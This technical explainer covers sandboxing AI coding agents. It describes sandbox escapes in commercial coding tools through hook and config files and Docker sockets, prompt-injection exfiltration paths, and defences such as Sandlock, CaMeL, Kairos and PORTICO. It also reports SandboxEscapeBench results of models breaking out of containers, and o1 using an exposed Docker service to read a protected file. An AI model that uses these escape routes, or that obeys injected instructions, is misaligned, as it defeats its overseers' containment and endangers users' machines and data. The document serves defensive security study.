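What T includes therefore depends on whether the outside programs are assumed to work as designed. If they are, their manuals describe what they will do with the sandbox's output, and in the case of Ana's editor, that behavior is already enough to reach her account. If an attacker may find a flaw in an outside program, T has to include everything that program has the rights to do, not just what its manual describes.

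### Seven findings in four coding tools

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) summarizes seven findings that the firm Pillar Security published in July 2026. The findings affect Codex, the AI code editor Cursor, and two Google products, Antigravity and the command-line agent Gemini CLI.

| Product | Assumption that failed | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The Python interpreter in a project folder is the one the user put there | Fixed the flaw |
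| Cursor | Git keeps its settings in a folder called .git | Fixed the flaw |
| Cursor | Hook settings in a project come from the user | Fixed the flaw |
| Antigravity | Editor tasks in a project come from the user | Lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | A list of forbidden system features is complete | Lowered the severity |
| Codex | A command with a harmless name is harmless with any arguments | Fixed the flaw and paid a bounty |
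| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Limits on the agent also limit a local service that acts for it | Three different responses |

In the first four rows, as with Ana's editor, the agent changed a file its policy let it change, and a program outside the sandbox acted on that file. Developers designed those programs at a time when people wrote project settings and other people usually reviewed them.

The last row concerns Docker. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 2* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes sending nearly the same report to the makers of Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. Cursor's developers rated the problem high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational because Codex's current permissions block local sockets unless the user allows them. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.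 Cohen and colleagues list the finding as fixed, which is true only for Cursor.

Google considered the two Antigravity findings hard to exploit and did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. An attacker first needs a developer to trust a repository that contains hidden instructions. Pillar replied that developers who use these agents take that risk every day. Pillar has the better argument, because reading strangers' code is a large part of what a coding agent does.

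Pillar sells a product that monitors such handoffs, so it has a commercial interest in finding them, but Cursor's fixes and OpenAI's bounty confirm that several of the findings were real. At least three concern macOS, which uses a different sandbox mechanism, Seatbelt, but only one of these, the incomplete list of forbidden features, depends on Seatbelt itself. Editors also read project files on Linux, and Docker accepts requests there. The findings don't show how often attackers use such handoffs.

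### A failure of the sandbox or of the policy?

On one reading, these sandboxes worked, because the kernel blocked what the policy prohibited and the mistakes were in the policy and the programs around it. When an agent writes to a permitted file, the kernel can't detect that an editor will later interpret the contents as a command. The editor is a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, and no change to the kernel's checks would have made Cursor's hook settings safe. The replies from OpenAI and the Gemini CLI team about Docker fit this reading, since both attributed the risk to the user's setup or to a limit they had already documented.

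On the other reading, a sandbox that permits this has failed at its purpose. Ana uses one to protect her computer, and "commands can write only to the project" suggests that the rest of the machine is safe. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, the US government's record of the hook flaw, lists sandbox escape as a possible result, even though the agent only had to write a project file. Cohen and colleagues go further, arguing that an agent that can write other systems' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place".

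The disagreement is partly about which effects to count. E(c) covers the confined code and its child processes, and by that measure the guarantee held wherever the agent stayed within its policy. A user who counts the responses of outside programs wants a stronger promise:

Reach(P) ⊆ the effects that the user meant to allow.

A kernel sandbox can't guarantee this alone, because the guarantee also depends on programs the sandbox doesn't confine. The product's maker can often do more. Cursor's developers supplied both the sandbox and the editor that ran the hooks, so from their users' point of view it was reasonable to call this a sandbox failure. That label is harder to justify when the outside program is Docker, which users install separately, provided that the agent's default settings block access to it.

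Cohen and colleagues' claim is too strong as a general rule. A Nix build also produces a library that other programs later run, yet its sandbox still protects the machine doing the build. The Antigravity list is a simpler case than the others because its policy allowed too much from the start.

### Making configuration and hook files read-only

The most direct defence is to deny P write access to files that control outside programs. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists this among its mandatory controls. The control covers settings for hooks, local MCP servers and the agent itself, including those inside the project. The user can't approve an exception through the editor and has to change such a file by hand. Cohen and colleagues would let the agent make the change after explicit approval. NVIDIA's version is safer for a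 user who approves prompts without reading them, but it creates more manual work.

Products implement this defence to different degrees. Codex protects folders named .git, .codex and .agents. In some projects, .git is a small file that points to a folder elsewhere, so a rule based only on the name can miss the settings it is meant to protect. OpenAI says Codex also protects the folder that the file points to. Users can add their own rules. One of OpenAI's example profiles blocks writes to .devcontainer, which holds the settings an editor uses to set up a development container.

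Anthropic's sandbox-runtime package blocks writes to git hooks and several Claude Code settings, but the protection has gaps on Linux. Anthropic says the package builds its list of protected paths there once, at launch. The list reliably covers the project's top folder, and a brief search adds some copies of the protected files in subfolders, but it doesn't cover a repository that the agent downloads later. On macOS, the package checks each write as it happens, so it covers new repositories too.

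Running all of Claude Code inside this sandbox also requires write access to its settings folder. Users have to block the sensitive files there themselves. Otherwise, one session could save a hook that runs without a sandbox the next time Claude Code starts.

This defence interferes with everyday work. If Ana asks the agent to add a git hook or connect a new MCP server, it can't finish the job. Codex's prompts before commits are another interruption caused by the same defence.

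It also can't cover every file that runs. Build files and tests contain commands, and changing them is often the agent's task. NVIDIA recommends elsewhere that agents write only to places from which nothing runs. That rule would suit an agent that drafts reports, but a coding agent could hardly work under it.

### Treating the output as untrusted input

For the files that must stay writable, Docker recommends treating the agent's changes like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. Ana should read the changes before she commits them, builds the project or opens it in her editor, because each can run code.

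The usual command for reviewing changes, git diff, doesn't show hooks stored inside .git, so Ana has to check those separately. Docker also offers a mode where the agent works on its own branch, which makes its changes easier to compare. The agent can still write to the whole repository, so the branch is not a security boundary. Anthropic recommends that, after an unattended session, the user review every path they left writable and, on Linux, anything the session created.

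Reviewing takes time, and a long list of changes can cause approval fatigue just as repeated prompts do. Ana can reduce the work by running builds and tests inside the sandbox, so that she needs to review the changes only before something outside uses them. She still has to catch any back door hidden in code that looks ordinary.

The alternative is to confine the program that reads the output. NVIDIA recommends putting the whole editor in the sandbox, along with everything it starts. If every program that responds to the agent's output has only the rights in P, then T(P) ⊆ P and the reach is no larger than the policy. The editor may still run a hostile task, but the task can do only what the agent could already do.

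This is less convenient for Ana, who may want her editor to open other projects or use her login keys. If she adds those rights to the shared sandbox, the agent gets them too. Separate sandboxes would avoid that, but an editor with more rights than the agent could again act on the agent's files.

When a command doesn't work in the sandbox, Claude Code lets users exempt it completely, but Anthropic notes that a tool may work if the user grants access to just one more folder or host. Granting only that access takes longer to set up, because the user has to find out what the tool needs.

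### Reviewing what each allowed service can reach

An allowlist names the services a sandbox can contact, but not the systems those services can contact. For each entry, the person writing the policy should find out where the service can connect, which other clients can read what it stores, and what it will do on request. If the service runs complicated code, they should use the pessimistic version of T, in which an attacker controls the service.

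OpenAI's technical report on the July incident describes a new design based on this assumption, in which an attacker could take over any single workload, service or machine. High-risk workloads are not allowed "direct or transitive" internet access, where transitive means through another system. They can get internet content only from a service that provides cached content for specific needs. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services that these workloads can still contact.

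Two layers enforce the network limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster of machines. Other controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network limits or opening a new route out. OpenAI also plans regular automated tests of the sandbox and its supporting services. These measures should reduce how far an attacker can get, even with another flaw in an allowed service, but the plan is still in progress and the report gives no test results.

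The stricter controls have slowed research considerably. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that they came "at the cost of research velocity", and in late August some research workloads were still waiting for upgrades. OpenAI has not published how much of the delay came from the network controls alone. A smaller company would notice the effect most when adding software. If its package server has no internet access, a developer who needs a new library has to wait until somebody copies it in.

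Local services need the same review. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), a developer's account of a sandbox for agents, lists several ways to limit Docker and explains why people rarely use them:

- Authorization plugins can check each request, but they are annoying to configure.
- A setting can map the root user inside a container to an ordinary account outside, but it breaks containers and stored data that expect real root.
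- Docker can run entirely under the user's account, with some limits on networking and storage.

Even with the last option, a Docker service running as Ana may have access to files that her agent's sandbox blocks. The safest default is to deny the agent access to Docker. Ana then has to start containers herself, which is a nuisance if the project's tests need a database in one.

### Giving the agent narrow credentials

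A client's credential often determines what a service will do for that client. If the agent's token for packages.example permits only downloads, the agent can't use that token to leave files for other sandboxes. A separate token for each sandbox also lets the server keep each sandbox's files apart and lets an administrator cut off one agent without stopping the others.

NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the current task requires. Ideally, a separate program called a broker issues short-lived tokens and keeps the long-lived credentials out of the agent's reach. Anthropic's git proxy has a similar design.

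Narrow credentials take work to maintain. Somebody has to decide what each task needs, and the agent has to stop if the task turns out to need more. A token may also expire during a long run. Some services offer only broad tokens, so the broker or a proxy has to check individual requests.

The token also limits only what a service does for the agent. Ana's editor runs with her own rights, so narrowing the agent's token does not restrict a task that the editor starts.

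## Sandlock: giving each stage of a task different rights

A single policy for an agent's whole task must grant every right that any part of the task needs. Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng described in May 2026, lets a developer divide a task into stages and give each stage its own policy. It enforces its limits with Landlock and seccomp, without root privileges or container images.

### The setting and the threat model

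Wang and Zheng designed Sandlock for a developer's own computer, where an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute alongside the developer's source code and login keys. They assume that any command may run an attacker's code or read an attacker's text. Their threat model excludes kernel flaws, attackers who already have elevated privileges, and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. Sandlock can cap memory and the number of processes, but they consider the kernel's own resource controls stronger against a program that tries to evade such caps.

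A fixed policy also handles some agent tasks badly. Installing a project's packages requires network access and permission to write to the package folder, but the tests that run next should have neither. A single command may both install the packages and run the tests, and nobody knows beforehand which programs it will start.

### Fixed rules and run-time decisions

Sandlock therefore separates rules it can set before a command starts from decisions that depend on what the command does. The kernel enforces the rules, and a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox, makes the decisions.

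| Question | What decides it |
|---|---|
| May the command read this folder? | Landlock |
| May it connect to port 443 on any computer? | Landlock |
| May it use a dangerous system call that Landlock does not cover? | Seccomp filter |
| May it connect to this particular server? | Supervisor |
| May it send this kind of web request to this path? | Proxy, to which the supervisor redirects the connection |
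| Should this change to a file take effect now? | Supervisor |

If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock refuses the operation. It starts the command only after the Landlock rules, the filter and the supervisor are in place, so no untrusted code runs before then.

The supervisor looks up each permitted hostname once, at the start, and keeps that address for the whole run. This avoids the race in Codex's hostname check. But because the supervisor checks addresses, it can't tell apart two websites on the same server. Rules about web paths can tell them apart, but they work on encrypted traffic only if Sandlock's proxy decrypts it.

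### How the kernel consults the supervisor

The supervisor relies on seccomp user notification, one of the results a seccomp filter can return. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes the procedure. When a command tries to connect to a server, it works like this:

1. Before the command starts, its process installs a filter that returns "user notification" for connection requests. The kernel creates a file descriptor for the notifications, and the supervisor obtains a copy.
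2. The command requests a connection. The kernel suspends the calling thread without carrying out the request.
3. The supervisor receives the system call number, the register values, the thread's ID and a unique number for this notification.
4. One register holds a pointer to the server's address. The supervisor reads the command's memory at that location and copies the address.
5. The supervisor asks the kernel whether the notification is still valid. The thread may have ended and another process may have received its ID, or a signal may have interrupted the call. In either case, the supervisor must discard what it read.
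6. The supervisor sends back a result or an error number, which the kernel returns to the thread as though the call had run. Alternatively, the supervisor can tell the kernel to carry out the original call.

Letting the original call continue brings back the race that prevents seccomp filters from checking paths, because the kernel rereads the path from the command's memory, where it may have changed since the supervisor checked it. The manual page therefore warns that user notification "can not be used to implement a security policy". A supervisor should let a call continue only if another kernel check would block an altered version of it.

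Sandlock avoids the race for connections by never letting the original call continue. The supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy, duplicates the command's socket and uses the copy to make the connection itself. The manual page's objection doesn't apply because the kernel never reads the address a second time, so the command gains nothing by changing its memory afterwards. For file paths, Sandlock relies on Landlock.

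Starting a program is harder to handle. The supervisor can't do it on the command's behalf, because the new program has to replace the process that made the call. If the developer wants to inspect the new program's arguments, Sandlock freezes every thread and process that could alter them, reads them, and then lets the call continue. If it can't freeze them all, it refuses the call. This is more fragile because the supervisor has to find every process that shares the memory holding the arguments.

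The supervisor also adds to the trusted computing base. It runs outside the sandbox and reads data that an attacker may have written. Sandlock has about 7,000 lines of code, which makes it much smaller than the kernel but larger than Landlock.

### Why a command's name is only a signal

A developer can give the supervisor a function to run when the command starts a program or opens a connection. The function can read the new program's name and arguments, and it can tighten the policy during the run. For example, it could remove network access when the test runner starts, so the tests can't use the connection the installation needed.

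The same function can also block programs by name. The documentation for *sandlock-cli 0.8.3* includes an example that refuses any command line containing "curl". This stops an agent that uses curl out of habit, but hostile code can rename the tool or open a connection without it. Wang and Zheng's own example only flags the name. They describe the removal of network access, which works whatever the program is called, as the real control.

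A program's name is also an unreliable trigger for tightening the policy. If Sandlock removes network access only when the test runner starts, a hostile install script can use the network before then. The harness can usually distinguish installing packages from running tests before either step begins, so it can start each in a separate sandbox instead of relying on names.

### One task in two stages

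Suppose a customer sends Ana a bug report. She wants an agent to find which package causes the fault and check whether a public database, advisories.example, lists a known flaw in it. The agent needs the report, which a stranger may have written, and a private record of the packages each customer uses. It also needs network access. This is Willison's dangerous combination of private data, hostile text and an outside channel.

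Ana can divide the work between two programs. The reader uses a language model to study the report and the private file, and then prints the name of one package. The lookup is a short, ordinary program that takes a name and queries the database. A pipe, which is a one-way connection between two processes, carries the reader's output to the lookup:

```
reader   files    /usr, the model, report.txt, customers.csv
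         network  none
lookup   files    /usr
         network  advisories.example, port 443
pipe     reader -> lookup
```

The reader's model has to run on Ana's own machine, because a model on a provider's server would need a network connection. This rules out the strongest models, which are available only from providers.

If the report contains an instruction to send the customer file to collect.example, and the model obeys, the sandbox allows or refuses these attempts:

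| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| The reader connects to collect.example | Refused, because the reader has no network |
| The lookup opens the customer file | Refused, because no rule grants it |
| The lookup connects to collect.example | Refused, because only one server is on its list |
| The reader prints part of the customer file | Allowed |
| The lookup sends that text to advisories.example as a query | Allowed |
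| The reader names a harmless package to hide the real fault | Allowed |

No process can both read the customer file and use the network, but the pipe can carry customer data from the process that reads the file to the one that uses the network. A thief would still need to see the queries that reach advisories.example, for instance by running the database or reading its logs. The risk would be much greater if the allowed site were one where anyone can open an account and receive uploads.

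Ana can narrow the pipe by having the lookup accept only names from a fixed list of the 200 packages her project uses. One name then carries at most:

log₂ 200 ≈ 7.6 bits

Sending a customer file of 10,000 bytes (80,000 bits) this way would take over 10,000 queries, ignoring compression and timing signals. If Ana allows one query per report, very little can leak. The reader can still choose the wrong package, because a wrong name from the list looks just like a correct one.

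Wang and Zheng acknowledge that Sandlock controls what each stage can do but not what passes through the pipe, and that the developer has to choose a sensible division. If Ana gave the lookup access to the customer file for convenience, Sandlock would let the lookup read it.

The contents of the pipe matter even more when the next stage treats them as instructions. In another example in Sandlock's documentation, a planner writes a shell command and an executor runs it. The executor has access to private data but not to the network. A steered planner would control everything the executor does, so only the executor's policy would limit the harm.

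### Speed tests

Wang and Zheng tested Sandlock on a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U computer with 8 GB of memory, running Linux 6.18. Starting the trivial command echo took about 5 ms longer in Sandlock than without a sandbox. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock, although a harness that kept one container open for many commands would avoid most of that delay.

They also ran Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, with 50 clients making 100,000 requests. A separate test measured how long a short message took to make a round trip when the supervisor handled every send:

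| Measurement | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis writes per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the rate without a sandbox |
| Redis reads per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the rate without a sandbox |
| Time within which 99% of Redis requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | Roughly three times as long |
| Message round trip | 20 µs | 55 µs | 19 µs |

The Redis test used Sandlock's default fixed rules, so it shows that kernel rules add almost no overhead but reveals little about the supervisor. The message test shows that the supervisor adds 35 µs. This is negligible beside a request to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second, but could matter for a program that exchanges many small messages.

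These tests measure speed, not resistance to attack. Wang and Zheng also ran ten checks of whether Sandlock allowed and refused what its policy required, such as blocking a read outside the permitted folders, and it passed them all. The checks show that the rules work in ordinary cases, but none included an attempt to defeat the supervisor.

### Refusing to run on an old kernel

By default, Sandlock requires Landlock version 6, which arrived in Linux 6.12, and exits with an error if the kernel supports only an older version. Unlike Salaün's best-effort approach, this suits commands that people may not be willing to run unprotected.

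The rule has since become more flexible. Multikernel's *sandlock Go SDK* (2026), from August, lets a developer turn off individual protections or allow Sandlock to skip them on an older kernel. Enforcement is best-effort only for the protections the developer has marked as skippable, and Sandlock still gives no notice when it skips one.

Requiring a minimum Landlock version guarantees only the protections in that version. According to Sandlock's documentation, a Landlock rule for abstract UNIX sockets governs local sockets. That rule doesn't cover Docker's socket, which Landlock can restrict only in version 9 and later. Anyone who runs Sandlock beside Docker should test whether a sandboxed command can reach Docker's socket.

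### Tracking where data came from: CaMeL

Sandlock passes bytes through a pipe without recording where they came from. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses the harness to record the sources of data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A quarantined model, which has no tools, extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it.

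Suppose Ana asks CaMeL to send her release notes to whoever wrote the bug report. The plan might be:

```
report  = read_file("report.txt")
address = quarantined_model("find the author's address", report)
send_email(to=address, body=release_notes)
```

A hostile sentence in the report can make the quarantined model return the wrong address, but it can't add a line to the plan. The interpreter checks the tags before sending the email. A policy could block the email because the address came from an untrusted file, or because the address's owner isn't allowed to read the notes.

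*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a formal version of this protection, called noninterference. Let v(t, u) be a value that the system tags as trusted, computed from trusted input t and untrusted input u. Then:

v(t, u) = v(t, u′) for all u and u′.

A stranger can therefore write anything in the report without changing a trusted value. The access guarantee limits what effects a program can have, while noninterference limits who can influence those effects. The access guarantee alone doesn't protect Ana's customer file, so the file would benefit from noninterference.

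Researchers disagree about how much CaMeL interferes with ordinary work. They usually test it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, office and similar tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance there as comparable to that of an undefended agent, and Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67%. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, found a much larger drop in performance using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. CaMeL cut the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 0.2%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 82.7% to 38.0%. They were comparing CaMeL with their own design, and nobody was available to approve blocked actions, which may have lowered CaMeL's score. The evidence for CaMeL's security is strong, but developers should measure the loss of usefulness on their own tasks.

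CaMeL requires a harness built around it, two models, and a policy function for each tool. The plan must also exist before the agent reads any untrusted data. That data can determine which branch of the plan runs but can't add steps. This seriously restricts an agent fixing a failing test, because each step depends on the last file it read. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their test on open-ended tasks for this reason.

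Some information can still leak. Tallam and Miller point out that if a secret determines how many times a plan repeats a web request, the website can learn the secret by counting the requests. Errors and timing can also leak secrets, much like Lampson's covert channels. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it doesn't help if Ana pastes a stranger's instructions into her request.

The protection can fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three agents, each running CaMeL, to send a colleague a summary of job applications. A hostile instruction in the database passed through the first two agents as data. The coordinating agent then placed it in its request to the messaging agent, whose planning model treated it as part of a trusted instruction. The messaging agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.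 A Sandlock pipe that leads to another model has the same weakness.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, so that the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with the fix. The 0.2% rate suggests that standard attacks rarely exploit the gap, but the attack they built to exploit it worked, so the low rate doesn't mean the gap is safe to leave open.

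### Rights that depend on the step, and rights that expire

Other designs leave the agent free to plan as it goes but change its rights along the way. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google that writes a policy for each request and takes earlier steps into account. For example, if a user asks an agent to refund last week's sender, the agent must first read the list of transactions. It may then send money only to a person and in an amount listed there.

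A language model writes the Sapien policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads any outside text. Tiffany and colleagues tested these policies by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checking whether any permitted sequence of tool calls would achieve the attacker's goal. The test therefore doesn't depend on how well a model resists hostile text. The policies ruled out 93 to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo, but only 62 to 85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. Agents completed nearly as many tasks with the policies as without them.

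*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) focuses on rights that an agent keeps after it has finished with them. Its monitor, PORTICO, gives a coding agent a small initial set of rights and lets it request others listed in a written task contract. In the paper's example, an agent adding a timeout setting starts with access to one source file and its test. When the agent needs a second source file, PORTICO gives it a temporary handle for that file, then cancels the handle once the tests pass. The model can't extend or close the grant by declaring that it has finished, because PORTICO accepts only trusted events, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself ran.

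Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same rights at the same moments but never withdrew them. Agents tried to reuse an expired right in ten runs. PORTICO refused all ten attempts, and the other version allowed all ten. This confirms that revocation works as designed, but it doesn't show how often attackers would exploit leftover rights.

Revocation also made agents less useful. In additional tests on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts withdrew a right too early or gave the agent no way to get it back. Someone must also write a contract for each task, and Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long this takes.

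PORTICO does not stop the agent from misusing a right while that right is active. If the agent reads the customer file under a temporary grant and the contents remain in its conversation, it can still send them after the grant is cancelled. To prevent that, Ana would also have to withdraw network access. PORTICO covers only tools that go through it, so it needs a sandbox underneath to stop a script from opening the file directly.

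### Holding effects until more is known: Kairos

All these systems have to allow or refuse an action when the agent attempts it, but at that moment a harmful action may look just like ordinary work. Transactional enforcement delays this decision by holding the action's effects in a temporary state, then either applying them for real (committing them) or discarding them.

Sandlock can store a command's file changes separately and let the developer inspect them before they reach the project. By default, it commits the changes if the command succeeds and discards them if it fails. This default protects a project from half-finished work but not from a steered program, which can make harmful changes and exit successfully. Sandlock can't hold back network requests this way.

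Kairos, the design by Hempel and colleagues, runs the agent in a small virtual machine, and a monitor outside it handles every change to the project and every network request. The monitor releases a change or request if the values that control it come from trusted sources and the destination is allowed to receive the data. It refuses anything an explicit rule forbids and holds the rest where it can.

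In the paper's example, an agent follows a web guide that includes a step to add a git hook. Many legitimate guides include the same step, so the monitor holds the new file and lets the agent continue with a temporary copy of the project. When the agent commits its work, the hook runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger, but the monitor refuses the request. A second language model then reviews the whole sequence and discards the hook, so it never reaches the real project.

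A network request is harder to hold because the agent may need the reply. If the request changes something on a server, the monitor can hold it and give the agent a stand-in reply. If the agent is fetching a page, the reviewing model has to decide whether to allow the request before it is sent.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than without protection. When the monitor refused every uncertain effect, attacks succeeded about as rarely, but task completion fell to 42.7%. Most of the gain in task completion over this strict policy therefore comes from holding effects for review.

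Under attack, Kairos completed fewer open-ended tasks than an unprotected agent (37.1% compared with 55.5%), because later steps often depended on an effect that the monitor was holding. Attackers who rewrote their text over six rounds still succeeded 8.8% of the time. They did best when the user had told the agent to follow a document, because the reviewing model then treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

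The benchmarks also simulate their tools inside a single program, so Hempel and colleagues had to replace the virtual machine's boundary with an adapter. They therefore tested the rules and the reviewing model, but not the boundary. In separate measurements, they found that the boundary added about 2 ms to each file operation and 1.2 ms to each request.

Kairos works with an unmodified agent, a considerable advantage over CaMeL. But somebody has to declare which sources are trusted, which data is sensitive and who may receive it, and the agent's machine has to accept a certificate that lets the monitor decrypt its traffic. The monitor recognizes sensitive data by matching text, so it may miss the customer file if a hostile program encodes it first, and could release the file to a destination trusted for other purposes. Hempel and colleagues don't claim that Kairos chooses the right effects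 to release when data is deliberately disguised like this. They argue that every effect still has to go through the monitor, provided the virtual machine has no other way out.

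## When the kernel itself is the weak point: SandboxEscapeBench and Airlock

Bubblewrap, Landlock and Sandlock all rely on the Linux kernel to refuse forbidden actions, and the confined program makes its requests to that same kernel. Their access guarantee therefore depends on the kernel being sound. During 2026, developers disclosed record numbers of kernel flaws, and language models became able to exploit some of the known ones.

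### One kernel for every process

A Linux machine runs one kernel, which handles the system calls of every process, sandboxed or not. A container is a group of processes with its own namespaces and usually a seccomp filter. It looks like a separate machine from inside, but it runs on the host's kernel.

The kernel keeps each sandbox's rules in its own memory. A program that takes control of the kernel can therefore ignore the rules, read any file and interfere with any other process. Written out in full, the access guarantee has a condition:

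If the kernel is sound, then for every c, E(c) ⊆ P.

If the kernel has an exploitable flaw, the guarantee fails for every sandbox on the machine at once. A narrower policy helps only if it blocks the route to the flaw. Chromium's filter did not block an unused socket feature in which Project Zero reported a flaw in 2025.

Sometimes no practical policy would block the route to a kernel flaw. ITPro's *Cyber researchers sound alarm over a 15-year-old Linux kernel flaw* describes GhostLock, a flaw that every mainstream distribution had shipped since 2011. An attacker could reach it with the ordinary system calls that programs use to coordinate threads, so a filter could hardly have blocked them. Nebula Security, which found the flaw, said its exploit worked 97% of the time and also escaped containers.

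### User namespaces build sandboxes and expose the kernel

Bubblewrap and Chromium use user namespaces to set up a sandbox without administrator rights. Inside its own user namespace, a process can, for example, create a private network and configure it as root would.

These powers apply only inside the namespace, but ordinary kernel code carries out the requests. A reviewer of *[RFC PATCH v1 00/11] Landlock*, an early draft of Landlock's namespace controls, noted that much of this code was traditionally reserved for root. Any user can now reach it and any flaws it contains.

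Salaün (2026), in *[PATCH v3 00/12] Landlock*, lists six attacks from 2022 to 2026 that he says work only with capabilities gained through user namespaces. But one of them, Dirty Frag, combines two flaws, and its discoverer, Hyunwoo Kim, said that only one of them requires a namespace, according to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel Dirty Frag LPE Exploit Enables Root Access Across Major Distributions* (2026). Ubuntu's restrictions stopped that one, but Ubuntu loaded the component with the other flaw by default. Blocking user namespaces therefore removes many routes into the kernel, but not all.

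In response, Ubuntu restricts unprivileged users from creating user namespaces but allows exceptions for particular programs, while Debian and Arch's hardened kernel have a setting that stops unprivileged users from creating them at all. Salaün objects that a complete block removes a useful way to isolate programs.

Version 12 of Landlock, still in testing, lets a launcher make the choice for each program. If Ana's agent uses bubblewrap, the launcher can create the namespaces the sandbox needs and then enforce a ruleset that denies new ones. Salaün explains that a process may stay in the namespaces it already belongs to, so the agent's commands keep their restricted view of the machine. They can't create another user namespace, enter an existing one from outside or acquire a new reference to one. This closes one way to reach more kernel code, but the code that ordinary system calls use stays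 exposed.

### SandboxEscapeBench: a container inside a virtual machine

Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, tested whether language models can break out of containers. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, is the work of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. It has 18 tasks in three layers:

| Layer | Tasks | What the layer contains |
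|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | 4 | Kubernetes and related software, which manage containers across many machines |
| Runtime | 8 | The programs that start containers, and the settings they use |
| Kernel | 6 | The host's kernel and the separation it enforces |

A model that escapes its container could damage the machine running the test, so SandboxEscapeBench puts each container inside a virtual machine. A secret text, called a flag, is stored in the virtual machine's file system, outside the container. The model gets a shell in the container, usually as root, and succeeds if it submits the flag.

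The instructions told the model to escape but didn't name the weakness. The model could run any command but had no web search. Each task contained a publicly documented weakness, and the researchers confirmed with a reference solution that it could be exploited.

During development, models found four routes that the researchers hadn't planned. Two used default login details for the virtual machine, and two used a kernel flaw other than the one under test. The researchers closed all four.

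### Wrong settings and kernel flaws

The three layers don't separate configuration mistakes from software flaws. One of the six kernel tasks, for example, uses a setting that exposes the host's processes to the container. Sorting the tasks by kind of weakness gives a different picture:

| Kind of weakness | Tasks | Difficulty, from 1 to 5 | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The settings grant too many rights | 8 | Six at 1 or 2, two at 3 | Correct the settings |
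| The container software has a flaw | 5 | Two at 3, two at 4, one at 5 | Update that software |
| The kernel has a flaw | 5 | Three at 3, two at 5 | Update the kernel |

One expert set the difficulty ratings from the time a security professional would need, and two others largely agreed with them.

When a program exploits a kernel flaw, the access guarantee fails. This differs from a configuration mistake, where the kernel may still enforce its policy perfectly. For example, if a container has access to Docker's socket, the guarantee holds, but Reach(P) is the whole machine.

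Misconfigurations also occur outside benchmarks. Marchand and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI reported in 2024. During a security exercise, OpenAI's o1 model found a Docker service left exposed on the test's host and used it to read a protected file.

### How often the models escaped

In the first round, each model had five runs at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run. The overall results for five of the models were:

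| Model | Share of runs in which it escaped |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each escaped in 40% of runs at difficulty level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. For Opus 4.5, these figures imply an escape in essentially every run at the two easiest levels, where all six tasks involve wrong settings. Its skill with kernel flaws is harder to judge because the 40% at level 3 covers three kernel flaws and four other weaknesses. Both models failed the two kernel tasks at level 5.

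The scores also depend on a model's willingness to do the task. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues couldn't establish why. But in 92% of its failed runs, GPT-5.2 stopped before using up its tokens.

Each tenfold increase in the number of tokens raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Many runs cost about a dollar. Telling Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, while GPT-5 gained little from the same help.

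Marchand and colleagues soon updated the paper with results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model escaped at least once in every task, including those at levels 4 and 5. They contrast this with a 56% success rate for Opus 4.5, although their main results put that rate at 49%.

The contrast exaggerates the speed of progress. The newer models had 100 million tokens per run, 40 times as many as the earlier models, and escaping once in five attempts is easier than escaping every time. Mythos Preview failed in 14 runs, which implies a success rate of about 84%. In all 14, the container or virtual machine had stopped responding, usually because an attempted exploit had crashed it. Still, the update shows that a model can now exploit known kernel flaws that the best models could not a few months earlier.

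### What the benchmark cannot show

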